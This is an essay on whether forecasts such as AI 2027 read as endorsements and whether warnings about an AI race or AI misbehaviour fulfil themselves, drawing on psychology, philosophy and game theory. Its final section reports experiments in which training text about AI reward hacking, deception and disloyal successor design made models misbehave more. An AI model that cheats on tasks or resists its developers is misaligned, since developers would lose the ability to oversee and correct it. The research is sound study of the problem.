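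In a second study, 67 men judged a date rape after reading an article on the causes of rape. The evolutionary article drew on Thornhill and Palmer's book. Men who read the social article again judged the rapist more harshly and recommended longer prison sentences. They also thought that men had more control over their sexual urges, which seems to partly explain their harsher judgments. Men who read the evolutionary article did not differ reliably from the control group on any of these measures.

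Critics of Thornhill and Palmer could fairly reply that the studies were too small to show that the book doesn't make readers more lenient toward rape. The bail study had fewer than 20 men per group, and given its standard errors, the evolutionary text could have lowered bail by about $115 or raised it by about $185. Bail and prison sentences also measure how much people excuse a crime rather than whether they approve of it, and probably few of Thornhill and Palmer's readers came to think that rape was good.

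Persson and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Description as Prescription?*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected data. They recruited 606 people who matched the British population demographically. After reading facts about men's sexual aggression, each person watched one of three videos: an evolutionary explanation by the psychologist David Buss, a social explanation by Jackson Katz, or a film about nature. They then read an ambiguous account of a rape and judged how much the man and the woman were each to blame.

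People who had watched Buss blamed the victim more than people who had watched Katz. Biological essentialism, here the belief that gender roles are natural and unchangeable, mediated this difference. But neither group differed from people who had watched the nature film, and the videos had no effect on how much people blamed the man.

Persson and colleagues conclude that evolutionary psychology can increase victim-blaming. Their comparison with Katz's video fits that conclusion, but it would fit equally well if Katz's video reduced victim-blaming and Buss's evolutionary video had no effect. The comparison with the nature film was meant to distinguish between these explanations but didn't. Still, if the groups were equal in size, each video had roughly 200 viewers, so a large effect of Buss's video would probably have shown up in that comparison.

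### Leaving a default in place

Dar-Nimrod and colleagues suggest that many men already assume, without thinking much about it, that male sexual behaviour has a biological basis. These men learn little from an evolutionary text, while a social one challenges their assumption. On this view, men who read an evolutionary explanation simply keep the tolerant attitude they already had. The British results fit this reading too.

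That would partly vindicate sociobiologists, since their explanations would not be making readers more tolerant. But critics could answer that an explanation that confirms an existing prejudice is still a missed chance to weaken it. They could add that readers' default view may come from years of popular articles about evolution, a possibility Dar-Nimrod and colleagues accept.

The default also varies by subject. Dar-Nimrod and Steven Heine had earlier given women false explanations of a supposed male advantage in mathematics. Women who read a genetic explanation did no worse on a test than a control group, and women who read a social explanation did better. But when other researchers told people that men and women differ in their ability to identify plants, a subject on which few people probably had firm opinions, the genetic explanation sometimes made them differ from the control group.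 Explanations may therefore have more influence when people haven't yet formed an opinion.

A reader who has long assumed that great powers compete over every new weapon may find nothing new in a forecast of an AI race, while a reader who has never thought about such competition may take the forecast as a guide to what is normal.

### Coming to terms with what seems certain

Arguments that an outcome is inevitable may also make people like it more, because they come to expect it. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) surveyed 288 people just before the 2000 American presidential election and varied how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore seemed to win. Both Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate as more desirable when he seemed more likely to win, even if they opposed him. In a second study, 203 students considered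 a possible change in their tuition fees. When the stakes were high enough for them to care, they rated even unwelcome changes more favorably as those changes became more likely.

People can also react the other way. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Students who read that the new limits would definitely take effect liked them more than a control group did. Students who read that the limits would probably pass, but still needed a vote, tended to like them less. Both reactions came from students who drove often.

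A second experiment, with 258 Americans, concerned a ban on using mobile phones while driving. When the ban was certain, people thought it less important to be able to use a phone while driving. When there was even a small chance that officials would vote the ban down, people thought being able to do so was more important. Neither reaction occurred when the ban was in India, so people were probably not just inferring from the ban's certainty that it must be a good law.

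If the same holds for AI, calling superintelligence "inevitable" would encourage people to accept it, while calling it "very likely" would stiffen their opposition. The election study suggests instead that acceptance grows gradually as an outcome becomes more likely. The results may differ because a ban takes away something people are used to doing, while an election doesn't. AI could resemble the ban if readers think mainly of losing their jobs, or the election if they think mainly of a new technology.

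People may also come to accept a change only once it takes effect. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, surveyed people shortly before and shortly after changes they knew were coming. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it had taken effect. The same was true of people in Ontario with a smoking ban and Americans with Donald Trump's presidency. The size of the shift depends on the issue, as Laurin notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*. American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade*, but attitudes shifted less after the court legalised same-sex marriage. If AI follows this pattern, the arrival of a system that people dreaded could do more to make them accept it than any forecast did.

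These people came to see an outcome as more desirable, or at least less bad, which is not quite the same as accepting it morally. Laurin describes them as "twisting our perceptions to make ourselves feel better", so a writer who points out that "inevitable" does not mean "good" would be correcting an inference they never made.

### Testing readers of AI forecasts

None of these experiments used a text about AI. Their questions were about customs, crimes and local laws, which most people know from experience, while hardly anyone has experienced an arms race between superpowers. The results make it plausible that some readers think *AI 2027* approves of what it predicts, but they aren't enough to estimate whether that is one reader in fifty or one in three.

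Researchers could easily test directly whether readers take a warning about an AI race as approval of one. They could randomly assign people to read the race ending of *AI 2027*, an account of the same technology without a race, or something unrelated, then ask whether the author wants a race, whether it is acceptable for a country to race, and whether the reader's own country should. To have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Tworek and Cimpian found in adults, they would need about 215 people per group, or about 650 in total, slightly more than Persson and colleagues recruited. Asking everyone about AI races before they read anything would also show what default view, if any, they brought to the forecast.

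## When is a reader right to hear an endorsement?

Even if half the readers of *AI 2027* thought its authors wanted a race, that wouldn't show that those readers had reasoned badly. Hume's point was about what a description entails, and "States will race" does not entail that its author approves of racing. But evidence can support a conclusion without entailing it, as when people see a wet umbrella and reasonably conclude that it is probably raining. Authors choose what to write about, and readers can learn something about them from that choice.

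### How much a forecast reveals

Suppose that 1,000 people could write a forecast of an AI race, and that 300 of them approve of racing. Each of the 300 has a 60% chance of writing the forecast, perhaps to encourage a race, and each of the other 700 has a 30% chance. Half of the approving authors would add a disclaimer such as "this is not a recommendation", and so would 95% of the other authors. These numbers are invented.

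| Group | Approve | Do not approve | Share who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Write the forecast | 180 | 210 | 46% |
| Write it with a disclaimer | 90 | about 200 | 31% |
| Write it without one | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

A reader who knows only that somebody wrote the forecast should raise their estimate of the chance that the author approves from 30% to 46%. A disclaimer brings it back to 31%. It lowers it no further because an author who secretly wanted a race could easily add one. Omitting the disclaimer is stronger evidence, since nearly everyone who doesn't approve includes it.

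Actions that take more effort are better evidence of what a forecaster wants. If only 5% of forecasters who approve of a race, but half of those who don't, would also spend a year campaigning for a treaty against racing, then about 8% of the campaigners would approve of a race. A denial is also better evidence if it came before the criticism. Edward Wilson could quote warnings he had published before his critics attacked him, when he had less need to protect himself.

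The content of a forecast can also count against approval. People who want an AI race are unlikely to write that it ends in human extinction. If 10% of them would write such a story, and 30% of everyone else would, then a reader who initially saw a 30% chance that the writer approved should lower it to 12.5% after reading the story. *AI 2027* therefore offers better evidence against approval in its race ending than in its footnote.

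Readers also differ in how likely they think approval is before they read a forecast, so two readers can both reason well and still disagree about the author's wishes. Someone who initially put the chance of approval at 5% should end up at about 10% after reading the original forecast, not 46%.

### What a writer implies

People often convey things they do not state, which the philosopher H. P. Grice called implicatures in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He explained that listeners assume speakers are cooperating, which involves being truthful, relevant and as informative as the occasion requires. When a remark seems to fall short of this, listeners look for a thought that would make sense of it.

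Grice's best-known example is a teacher's reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job. The teacher praises the pupil's English and regular attendance and writes nothing else. The teacher knows that the employer wants more and knows the pupil well enough to provide it, so although the letter contains no criticism, the teacher must think the pupil is no good at philosophy. Grice also mentions "War is war", which is uninformative if taken literally. People usually say it to suggest that one shouldn't expect better, which is close to making an excuse.

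A prediction can imply advice in the same way. If a minister asks a consultant whether the country should join an AI race, and the consultant answers, "Everyone else will," the minister can fairly take this as a yes. But on Grice's account, a remark implicates approval only if readers have to suppose approval to make sense of it. Readers can make equally good sense of most forecasts of disaster by supposing that the writer wants to warn people.

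Grice noted that speakers can cancel an implicature by adding a clause, as the consultant would by saying, "Everyone else will, but we shouldn't." A disclaimer is more effective here than in the table because it settles what the author is telling readers, though not what the author privately thinks. After a clear denial, a reader would be wrong to say the author implied that we should race, but may be right to suspect that the author wants a race anyway.

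Rewording is less effective than cancelling the implicature. Grice thought many implicatures would survive a change of words, because they come from someone saying the thing at all. Replacing "optimal" with its definition removes the praise in the word, but the consultant's answer would imply the same advice however it was worded.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Thick concepts make the evaluation part of the statement. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave treachery, brutality and courage as examples, and Hilary Putnam gave "cruel". Someone who says that a child's teacher is very cruel has criticised the teacher and doesn't need to add that cruelty is bad. But a historian can use the same word to describe a king.

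Putnam argued that nobody can split "cruel" into a neutral description and a separate expression of disapproval, because people need to understand what is bad about cruelty to know which new cases count as cruel. Other philosophers think the split is possible. It is easier with "cur", because a writer who replaces it with "dog" loses only the contempt. Beaver and Stanley (2023) discuss the two words together in *The Politics of Language*.

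Readers are right to hear a judgement when a forecaster calls a government "reckless" or "prudent" for joining a race, but they have less reason to hear one when the forecaster says only that the government will join.

John Searle attacked the gap between "is" and "ought" more directly. In 1964 he argued roughly as follows:

1. Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones has therefore promised to pay Smith five dollars.
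3. Jones has therefore taken on an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is therefore under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones therefore ought to pay.

Searle argued that if Jones promised to pay someone money, it follows that he ought to pay it. The standard reply is that this needs a further premise, that people ought to keep their promises. An anthropologist could report that Jones owes the money under a society's rules without accepting those rules. Searle answered that the argument needs no further premise, because taking on an obligation is part of what "promise" means. But even if he was right, his argument works only because Jones promised something, and someone who predicts a race has not promised to join it.

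### Values in the choice of evidence

Forecasters also make value judgements before they choose their words. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more certainty that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

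Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a dioxin study disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancer makes people less likely to overlook a real danger, but more likely to restrict a harmless chemical. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had already answered that they would still have to decide when the evidence for a probability was good enough.

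If ignoring a real danger would be 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, it is worth warning people whenever the danger is more than 1% likely. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. So when someone publicises a 2% risk of catastrophe, a reader can infer a value judgement, but the judgement is that the catastrophe would be terrible, which is nearly the opposite of approval.

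An author's interests give readers another reason for suspicion. Critics often say that AI companies' warnings are advertisements, since a product that could threaten humanity must be very powerful. When OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, citing possible misuse, some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November.

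The charge is plausible, but if an honest company and a cynical one would both issue a warning, the warning is poor evidence of which kind of company issued it. A request for rules that would cost the company money is better evidence of honesty, unless the rules would hurt its smaller rivals more. Even a cynical company wants customers and doesn't want a catastrophe. Readers may be right to hear approval of the product, and of the company as the one to trust with it, but this is not approval of the danger. A warning can also be true even if the company benefits from it.

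### Bostrom on surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

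His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. He argues that civilisation could survive nuclear bombs that were easy to make only if states watched people closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack.

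As an illustration, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software sends suspicious footage to "patriot monitoring stations". The names sound like satire, but he also estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP, and he thinks it might save money overall by reducing crime.

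Some people repeated the argument without its condition. The Next Web's 2019 headline, *Oxford philosopher's newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains*, presented the hypothesis as a prediction. Xiaohu Zhu, who translated a draft by Bostrom into Chinese as *弱势世界假设* (2018), wrote in the foreword, "We need to improve the ability of preventive policing and global governance."

Bostrom claims only a *pro tanto* reason for surveillance, one that other reasons may outweigh. He regards the hypothesis as an open question and offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against surveillance.

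Still, Zhu's reading had some basis. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He argues that a state which waits until a black ball appears may not have time to build a surveillance system, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. A reader who puts these claims together could reasonably guess that he leans towards building such a system.

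Bostrom also spends far more of the paper on the need for surveillance than on its dangers, although he mentions that it could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to deviate. In Grice's example, the teacher conveys his opinion of the student by saying nothing about philosophy. But Bostrom cancels any such implicature by telling readers not to take his brief treatment of the objections as a sign that they are weak. Readers can therefore correctly say that he sees "a considerable reason in favor" of much stronger surveillance, but not that he proposed it.

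In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and stressed the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. Both objections address Bostrom's argument and don't depend on what he privately wanted.

### Hanson's society of copied minds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a future that many readers found repellent. "Ems" are emulations of human brains that run on computers. Hanson predicts that once ems are cheap, they will displace people from most jobs. Companies will copy the best workers many times, wages will fall to near subsistence, and most ems will exist only long enough to finish a short task. Biological humans will earn no wages, though their total wealth will grow fast.

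In Fitch's interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson said he was "trying to just be positive and not normative", using "positive" as economists do, to mean descriptive. Fitch accepted this. He pointed out, for instance, that assuming a future with little regulation, as Hanson did, is different from advocating one. Theorists make such assumptions to keep an analysis manageable.

Hanson's choice of subject isn't strong evidence of approval either. In Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson said that if the future is important enough for a hundred books on different scenarios, any scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves one. Someone who follows that rule will describe many futures they don't want.

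Hanson evaluates the em world in a chapter that opens with a section called "Evaluation". In his summary, it "does well" by the standards people usually apply to distant futures, which are how warm and moral the inhabitants are. He thinks it also does well by the utilitarian standard of how many creatures find their lives worth living. He also recommends policies, including faster research on modelling brain cells. That need not mean he wants ems sooner, since he expects the change to take people by surprise if cell models are the last technology ready. Readers who hear approval in this chapter are right, even though he says elsewhere that he is being descriptive.

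The economist Bryan Caplan found evidence of Hanson's outlook in how Hanson divided up his book. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that if Hanson were "really agnostic", about half the book would have been about biological humans, instead of something like 2%. This kind of inference is sensible, but Hanson offers another explanation. He writes that humans would be marginal to the em economy, which makes their fate harder to predict.

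Caplan also thought Hanson had frightened readers needlessly with "lurid language" about humans who would be "sidelined" and "earn zero wages". He argued that, in plain English, the scenario was very bright, since biological humans would become immensely prosperous. Readers could therefore take the same book as a threat or a promise, depending on which sentences they remembered.

Most early reviewers argued about whether Hanson was right, not about what he wanted. In *Book Review* (2016), Alexander objected that Hanson had overstated how well earlier forecasters had done. In *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson lists other doubts, such as whether wages would fall so low. He also reports that Alexander saw the em world as full of happy, complex creatures but still assigned it low moral value. Alexander could agree with much of Hanson's forecast while disagreeing with him about whether to welcome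 it.

### Judging a claim alone or in context

In 2018 the podcaster Sam Harris and the journalist Ezra Klein had a bitter argument over Charles Murray, co-author of a book suggesting that genes may help explain racial differences in average IQ scores. According to an article in Quillette (2018), it was hard to say what they disagreed about. Neither would take a position on the genetics, neither supported Murray's social policies, and both opposed silencing him. The article cited the blogger John Nerst, who concluded that they were really arguing over whether the subject was a matter of science or politics.

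Nerst described the difference partly in terms of decoupling, which means separating a claim from its context and judging it on its own. Harris wanted to do this with Murray's claims about IQ. Klein thought anyone discussing them also had to address their history and what people had used them to justify.

The case for decoupling is that a forecast is no less true because the wrong people welcome it. Readers could not properly assess Bostrom's example of easy nuclear bombs if they refused to consider it until he had answered for every government that might like his conclusion. If authors had to answer for every use of their work, those most worried about misuse would stop publishing first.

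The case for reading in context is that publishing is an act, done at a certain time and for a certain audience. The same paper on mass surveillance can convey something different to a philosophy seminar than to a minister who is about to buy cameras. Even a neutral tone can convey an attitude. An April 2026 article from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ argued that a news story that describes a shooting in calm institutional language implicitly adopts the authorities' stance and treats the victim's terror as secondary. Critics of Herman Kahn's tables of projected deaths from nuclear war could have made much the same argument.

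However, a reader who appeals to context must let it count against approval as well as for it. In the table of forecasters, adding a disclaimer lowers the chance of approval and omitting one raises it. The average of the two results, weighted by the number of forecasters in each group, must equal the original 46%. If a disclaimer made approval more likely, because it looked like a cover-up, then omitting one would have to make approval less likely. Similarly, a critic who takes a calm warning as a sign of complicity and an alarmed one as a sign of salesmanship is no longer learning anything from the tone.

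Decoupling also has a limit, because it helps readers judge whether a claim is true but not what its author wants. Someone who insists that Bostrom asserted only a conditional describes his paper correctly, but a citizen who wants to know whether Bostrom would vote for the cameras still has good reason to look at everything else he wrote.

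## Can a warning help to bring about what it warns of?

An official who dreads an AI race may still fund a national project because they expect other states to race. This official has understood the forecast of a race, so correcting misreadings would not change the decision. The question is whether the forecast made the race more likely.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of how a prediction can help to bring about what it predicts. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He imagined a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors queue to take out their money, and the bank fails because it can't repay everyone at once. His other examples include two nations that believe war between them is "inevitable". Each answers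 the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones until their stockpiles help to cause the war.

In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which he called a suicidal prophecy and most people now call a self-defeating one. It fails because people act on it, as when drivers hear that a traffic jam is coming and take another road.

It is easy to forget that a self-fulfilling prophecy must start out false. If the bank was insolvent all along, the rumour only made it fail sooner. If states would have raced to build AI anyway, a forecast of a race was simply correct. The outcome looks the same whether the belief was false or true at first, and Merton warned that the prophet will cite it "as proof that he was right from the very beginning".

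### What decides which way a prediction turns

The effect of a prediction depends largely on who hears it and what they can do about it. A depositor who believes the rumour does best to withdraw, but a central bank that hears the same rumour can lend the bank cash, which may prevent the run.

The stakes matter as well. Suppose a government and its rival each choose between racing to build AI and holding back. The table gives the government's score for each outcome in three imaginary situations. Higher scores are better.

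| Situation | Both hold back | Only the rival races | Only this government races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is insurance | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Racing is tempting | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| A two-sided race is ruinous | 4 | 0 | 5 | −10 |

Now a forecast raises the government's estimate that its rival will race from 5% to 50%. Where racing is insurance, the option with the better average score changes from holding back (3.8 against 2.95 for racing) to racing (2.5 against 2 for holding back). The government starts racing, and if its rival has read the same forecast, the rival races too. Where racing is tempting, the forecast changes nothing, because the government would have raced whatever it expected its rival to do. Where a two-sided race is ruinous, the government would have raced when it expected to be alone, but now it holds back because the average score for racing has fallen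 from 4.25 to −2.5.

*AI 2027* can push a government toward racing or away from it. Its story of a close Chinese rival may raise the government's estimate that others will race, while its race ending lowers the score in the last column. A government that believes only the story of the rival has a new reason to race, but one that also believes the ending may have a reason to stop, especially if it can reach an agreement with the rival.

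### Signs in the Petrified Forest

The best-known experiment on warnings that backfire took place in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where signs told visitors that thieves were carrying off 14 tons of fossil wood a year. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) tested four other signs there over five weekends, with 2,655 visitors. They placed marked pieces of wood along three paths and counted how many disappeared.

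| Message on the sign | Pieces taken | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of visitors have left it | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |

The first two signs convey what people do (a descriptive norm), and the other two convey what people approve of (an injunctive norm). Visitors took significantly more wood after the "many past visitors" sign than after the other three combined.

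The published experiment had no condition without a sign, so it can't by itself prove that the sign increased theft, though people often cite it as proof. All four signs may have reduced theft, with this one reducing it least. The difference between the first two signs, which gave opposite information about what visitors do, could also easily be due to chance. A popular book by Cialdini gives a theft rate of 2.92% with no sign, which Isegoria's *Everybody Else is Stealing Petrified Wood* (2009) repeats. A separate experiment, *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park*, found 2.1% in its control condition. These figures make an increase likely, but the result depends on 19 pieces of wood, and one visitor could have taken several of them.

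Park officials did not change their signs after seeing the results. Visitors had told rangers that hearing about heavy theft would make them less likely to steal, and the officials believed the visitors. If the experiment is right, people can be poor judges of how a message affects them, so asking officials whether an AI forecast made them more eager to race may not reveal much.

Petrified Forest National Park (2014) admitted on a blog that it had no good evidence for its old claim that people stole "a ton a month". CBS News' *On The Trail* reports that rangers who went back to places shown in old photographs were amazed to find that everything looked the same. One of the park's staff compared the old message to announcing that bluefin tuna are going extinct, "so you better eat some sushi". On this account, visitors may have been grabbing something before it ran out, whether or not they thought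 stealing was normal. A forecast that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest could create the same kind of hurry.

### The name of the game

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) studied expectations more directly by having pairs of students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They called it the Community Game for some pairs and the Wall Street Game for others. The rules and payments were identical, but cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game.

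This study had only 48 players, and later results vary a good deal. According to the review in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), Ellingsen and colleagues found a difference of 18.5 points among 448 people, and a 2020 study found 10.7 points among 204. Others found no difference, or a small one in the opposite direction. The paper's own experiment tested 188 people in groups of four. The community label increased contributions when the game was repeated, but not when people played once.

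Ellingsen and colleagues also tested why the label mattered. When the second player could see what the first had done before choosing, the label made no difference. If the word "community" made people kinder, it should have worked there too. The researchers concluded that labels change what players expect of each other, and that many people cooperate if they expect others to.

A forecast that rivals will race can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. It has most influence when governments have to guess what their rivals are doing, and less when inspectors can see inside the rivals' data centres.

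### Does economics make students selfish?

A course on how people behave might affect students the way a forecast would. Economists often assume that people pursue their own interests, and some researchers suspect that students who learn this assumption start to act on it.

For *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had students play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices and other students in 38.8%. Part of the gap arose because men defected more often and economics attracted more men, but about 17 points remained after the researchers controlled for sex, age and the version of the game. In a survey of professors, 9.3% of the economists gave nothing to charity, compared with 1.1% to 4.2% in other groups of disciplines.

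These comparisons can't separate the effect of studying economics from differences in who chooses to study it. Frank and colleagues acknowledged this, but offered what they called preliminary evidence that the teaching played a part. Critics doubted that teaching was the cause, and also that economics students were less cooperative in practice. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, argued that researchers should watch what students do outside games. They left letters containing cash in classrooms and concluded that economics students were, if anything, more cooperative. Frey and Meier (2003) also cite an earlier bargaining experiment, which led its researchers to conclude that economists are "born, not made".

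The most careful recent study, *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024), supports the sceptics. It followed students in four intermediate economics courses and compared their changes with those of other students over the same period. It found no discernible effect on selfishness, or on how selfish the students expected other people to be. Ifcher and Zarghamee, however, found that a brief lesson in standard economic assumptions made people act more in their own interest straight afterwards. The two results are compatible if the effect of a lesson fades, or if students who have already taken introductory economics have little left to learn about self-interest.

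Another finding from 1993 fits the game-label studies. When Frank and colleagues let students promise each other not to defect, economics majors defected 28.6% of the time and other students 25.9%, even though nobody could enforce the promises. A short conversation removed nearly all of the difference between the two groups, whether that difference came from studying economics or existed beforehand.

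### Did realists teach states to compete?

The political scientist Alexander Wendt made the best-known version of this argument about states in "Anarchy Is What States Make of It" (1992). He replied to realists that the absence of a world government doesn't determine whether two states are enemies. States learn whether they are enemies from how they treat each other, so two states that arm only out of caution, like the neighbours buying tanks, can teach each other to be enemies. Wendt pointed out elsewhere that Americans worry more about a few North Korean nuclear weapons than about hundreds of British ones.

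David Patrick Houghton later used Merton's terms to make a point like Oren's, arguing that theories of international politics can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. A minister taught that rivals always exploit weakness may refuse a rival's sincere offer, and the rival will then be less likely to make another.

Realists can reply that rivalry is much older than their theory and occurs among leaders who have never heard of it. The Sumerian cities of Lagash and Umma, for example, fought over land and water some 4,500 years ago. This is a strong objection to the claim that realist books cause rivalry. It is weaker against Wendt, who was writing about what states expect of each other, because the rulers of Lagash presumably had expectations about Umma.

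The ideal test of the two views would change a state's expectations and nothing else. Merton described a case a little like this, in which white trade unionists excluded black workers on the grounds that they broke strikes. He reported that black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted black workers. Among states, the usual example is the end of the Cold War, because Mikhail Gorbachev stopped treating the West as an enemy and the rivalry wound down surprisingly fast. But the Soviet economy was failing at the time, so a realist can say that Gorbachev gave up the rivalry because his country could no longer afford it.

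One warning also led rather directly to the weapon it warned about. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped to write, saying that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. The United States built the bomb. Germany never came close, and Allied investigators had established this by the end of 1944, but the Americans carried on. Szilard, who had wanted protection from a German bomb, spent the summer of 1945 trying to stop his own government from using one on Japan. Even in this case the letter's influence is uncertain, because the American effort stayed small until a British report in 1941 showed how a bomb could work.

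### Talk of an AI race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this worry to AI in a 2018 paper, "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks". They argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes rivals insecure and makes it harder for them to discuss safety together. They also warned that it could start a real race, in which developers would cut corners on safety. They recommended that people describe AI as a shared project with shared benefits.

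Few governments took the advice. By July 2025 the White House had titled its national AI plan "Winning the Race", and Aschenbrenner and others had argued publicly for an American victory. One would expect this if talk of a race fed the race, but also if Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had noticed a rivalry in its early stages. American officials had their own reasons to worry about China, and companies had commercial reasons to hurry once ChatGPT became popular. Years of warnings about a race may also have contributed to the September 2026 commitments on a slowdown, which makes the effect of the warnings harder to judge.

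The most quoted evidence about companies is a February 2023 post on X by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He wrote that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning that AI could kill everyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI, had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The forum thread *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* links to the post and suggests *Situational Awareness* as another example.

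Altman was there, so his account deserves some weight. But he was teasing a prominent critic of his company, and some of what he listed wasn't the effect of a warning. Helping a start-up meet an investor, for example, speeds it up regardless of what the helper says about extinction. An email Altman sent Elon Musk in May 2015, before they founded OpenAI, is better evidence. Altman thought that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He seems to have concluded this because he feared AI and who would control it, and he did so before he had a company to defend.

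Even so, the email shows only why one founder acted, not how much later powerful AI would have arrived without OpenAI or whether Altman would have started an AI company anyway. Warnings also drew people into safety research and persuaded some to stay out of AI companies, and nobody has a good estimate of the net effect. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worried about a different effect, writing that the idea that doom is inevitable is "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He may be right that people who have given up won't work on prevention, but we would need evidence about what such people do.

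### Models trained on warnings

AI systems learn from these warnings too. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a developer trains a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. To predict articles, stories and research papers about AI, the model has to learn how AI systems usually behave in them. The developer then has the model write an AI assistant's replies. If the assistants in its training texts mostly deceive people and resist shutdown, the model may be more likely to behave the same way.

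Alex Turner, who led the work on optimal policies and power-seeking, set out this hypothesis in a March 2025 essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He called for experiments, and for AI companies to act quickly if the results confirmed it. He told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

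Researchers at Anthropic had published an early test that January. They continued training a model on invented documents describing Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating at the task. The documents discussed cheating without showing examples of it, but the model cheated more. Further training of the kind companies normally use eliminated the worst cheating.

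Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) went further in *Alignment Pretraining* and trained models from scratch. Researchers can train the same model with and without particular texts, whereas they can't rerun the past decade without talk of an AI race. The team built four versions of a fairly small model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with nearly everything about AI filtered out, including science-fiction villains. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

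They then gave each model 4,174 dilemmas with two possible answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from AI safety texts, including *AI 2027*. In one, based on Agent-4's plan to make its successor loyal to itself, the model has to say whether it would design a successor that follows the developers' goals or the model's own. "Article" questions were on subjects covered in the invented documents, and "textbook" questions were on subjects deliberately left out of them.

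| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI texts filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of adding good examples is large, and it extends to subjects that the added documents didn't cover. The harm from adding bad ones is much smaller, at six points on the article questions and zero on the others. A model that picked answers at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% is little evidence that the model prefers bad answers.

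The filtered model is better evidence that existing texts do harm, since removing them reduced bad choices by 14 points on one set and 18 on the other. But the filter removed novels, news and technical papers along with the warnings, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from warnings by people like Bostrom or Hendrycks and how much came from stories like *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 commits murder. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once because of the cost, and choosing between two answers is very different from sabotaging a real project.

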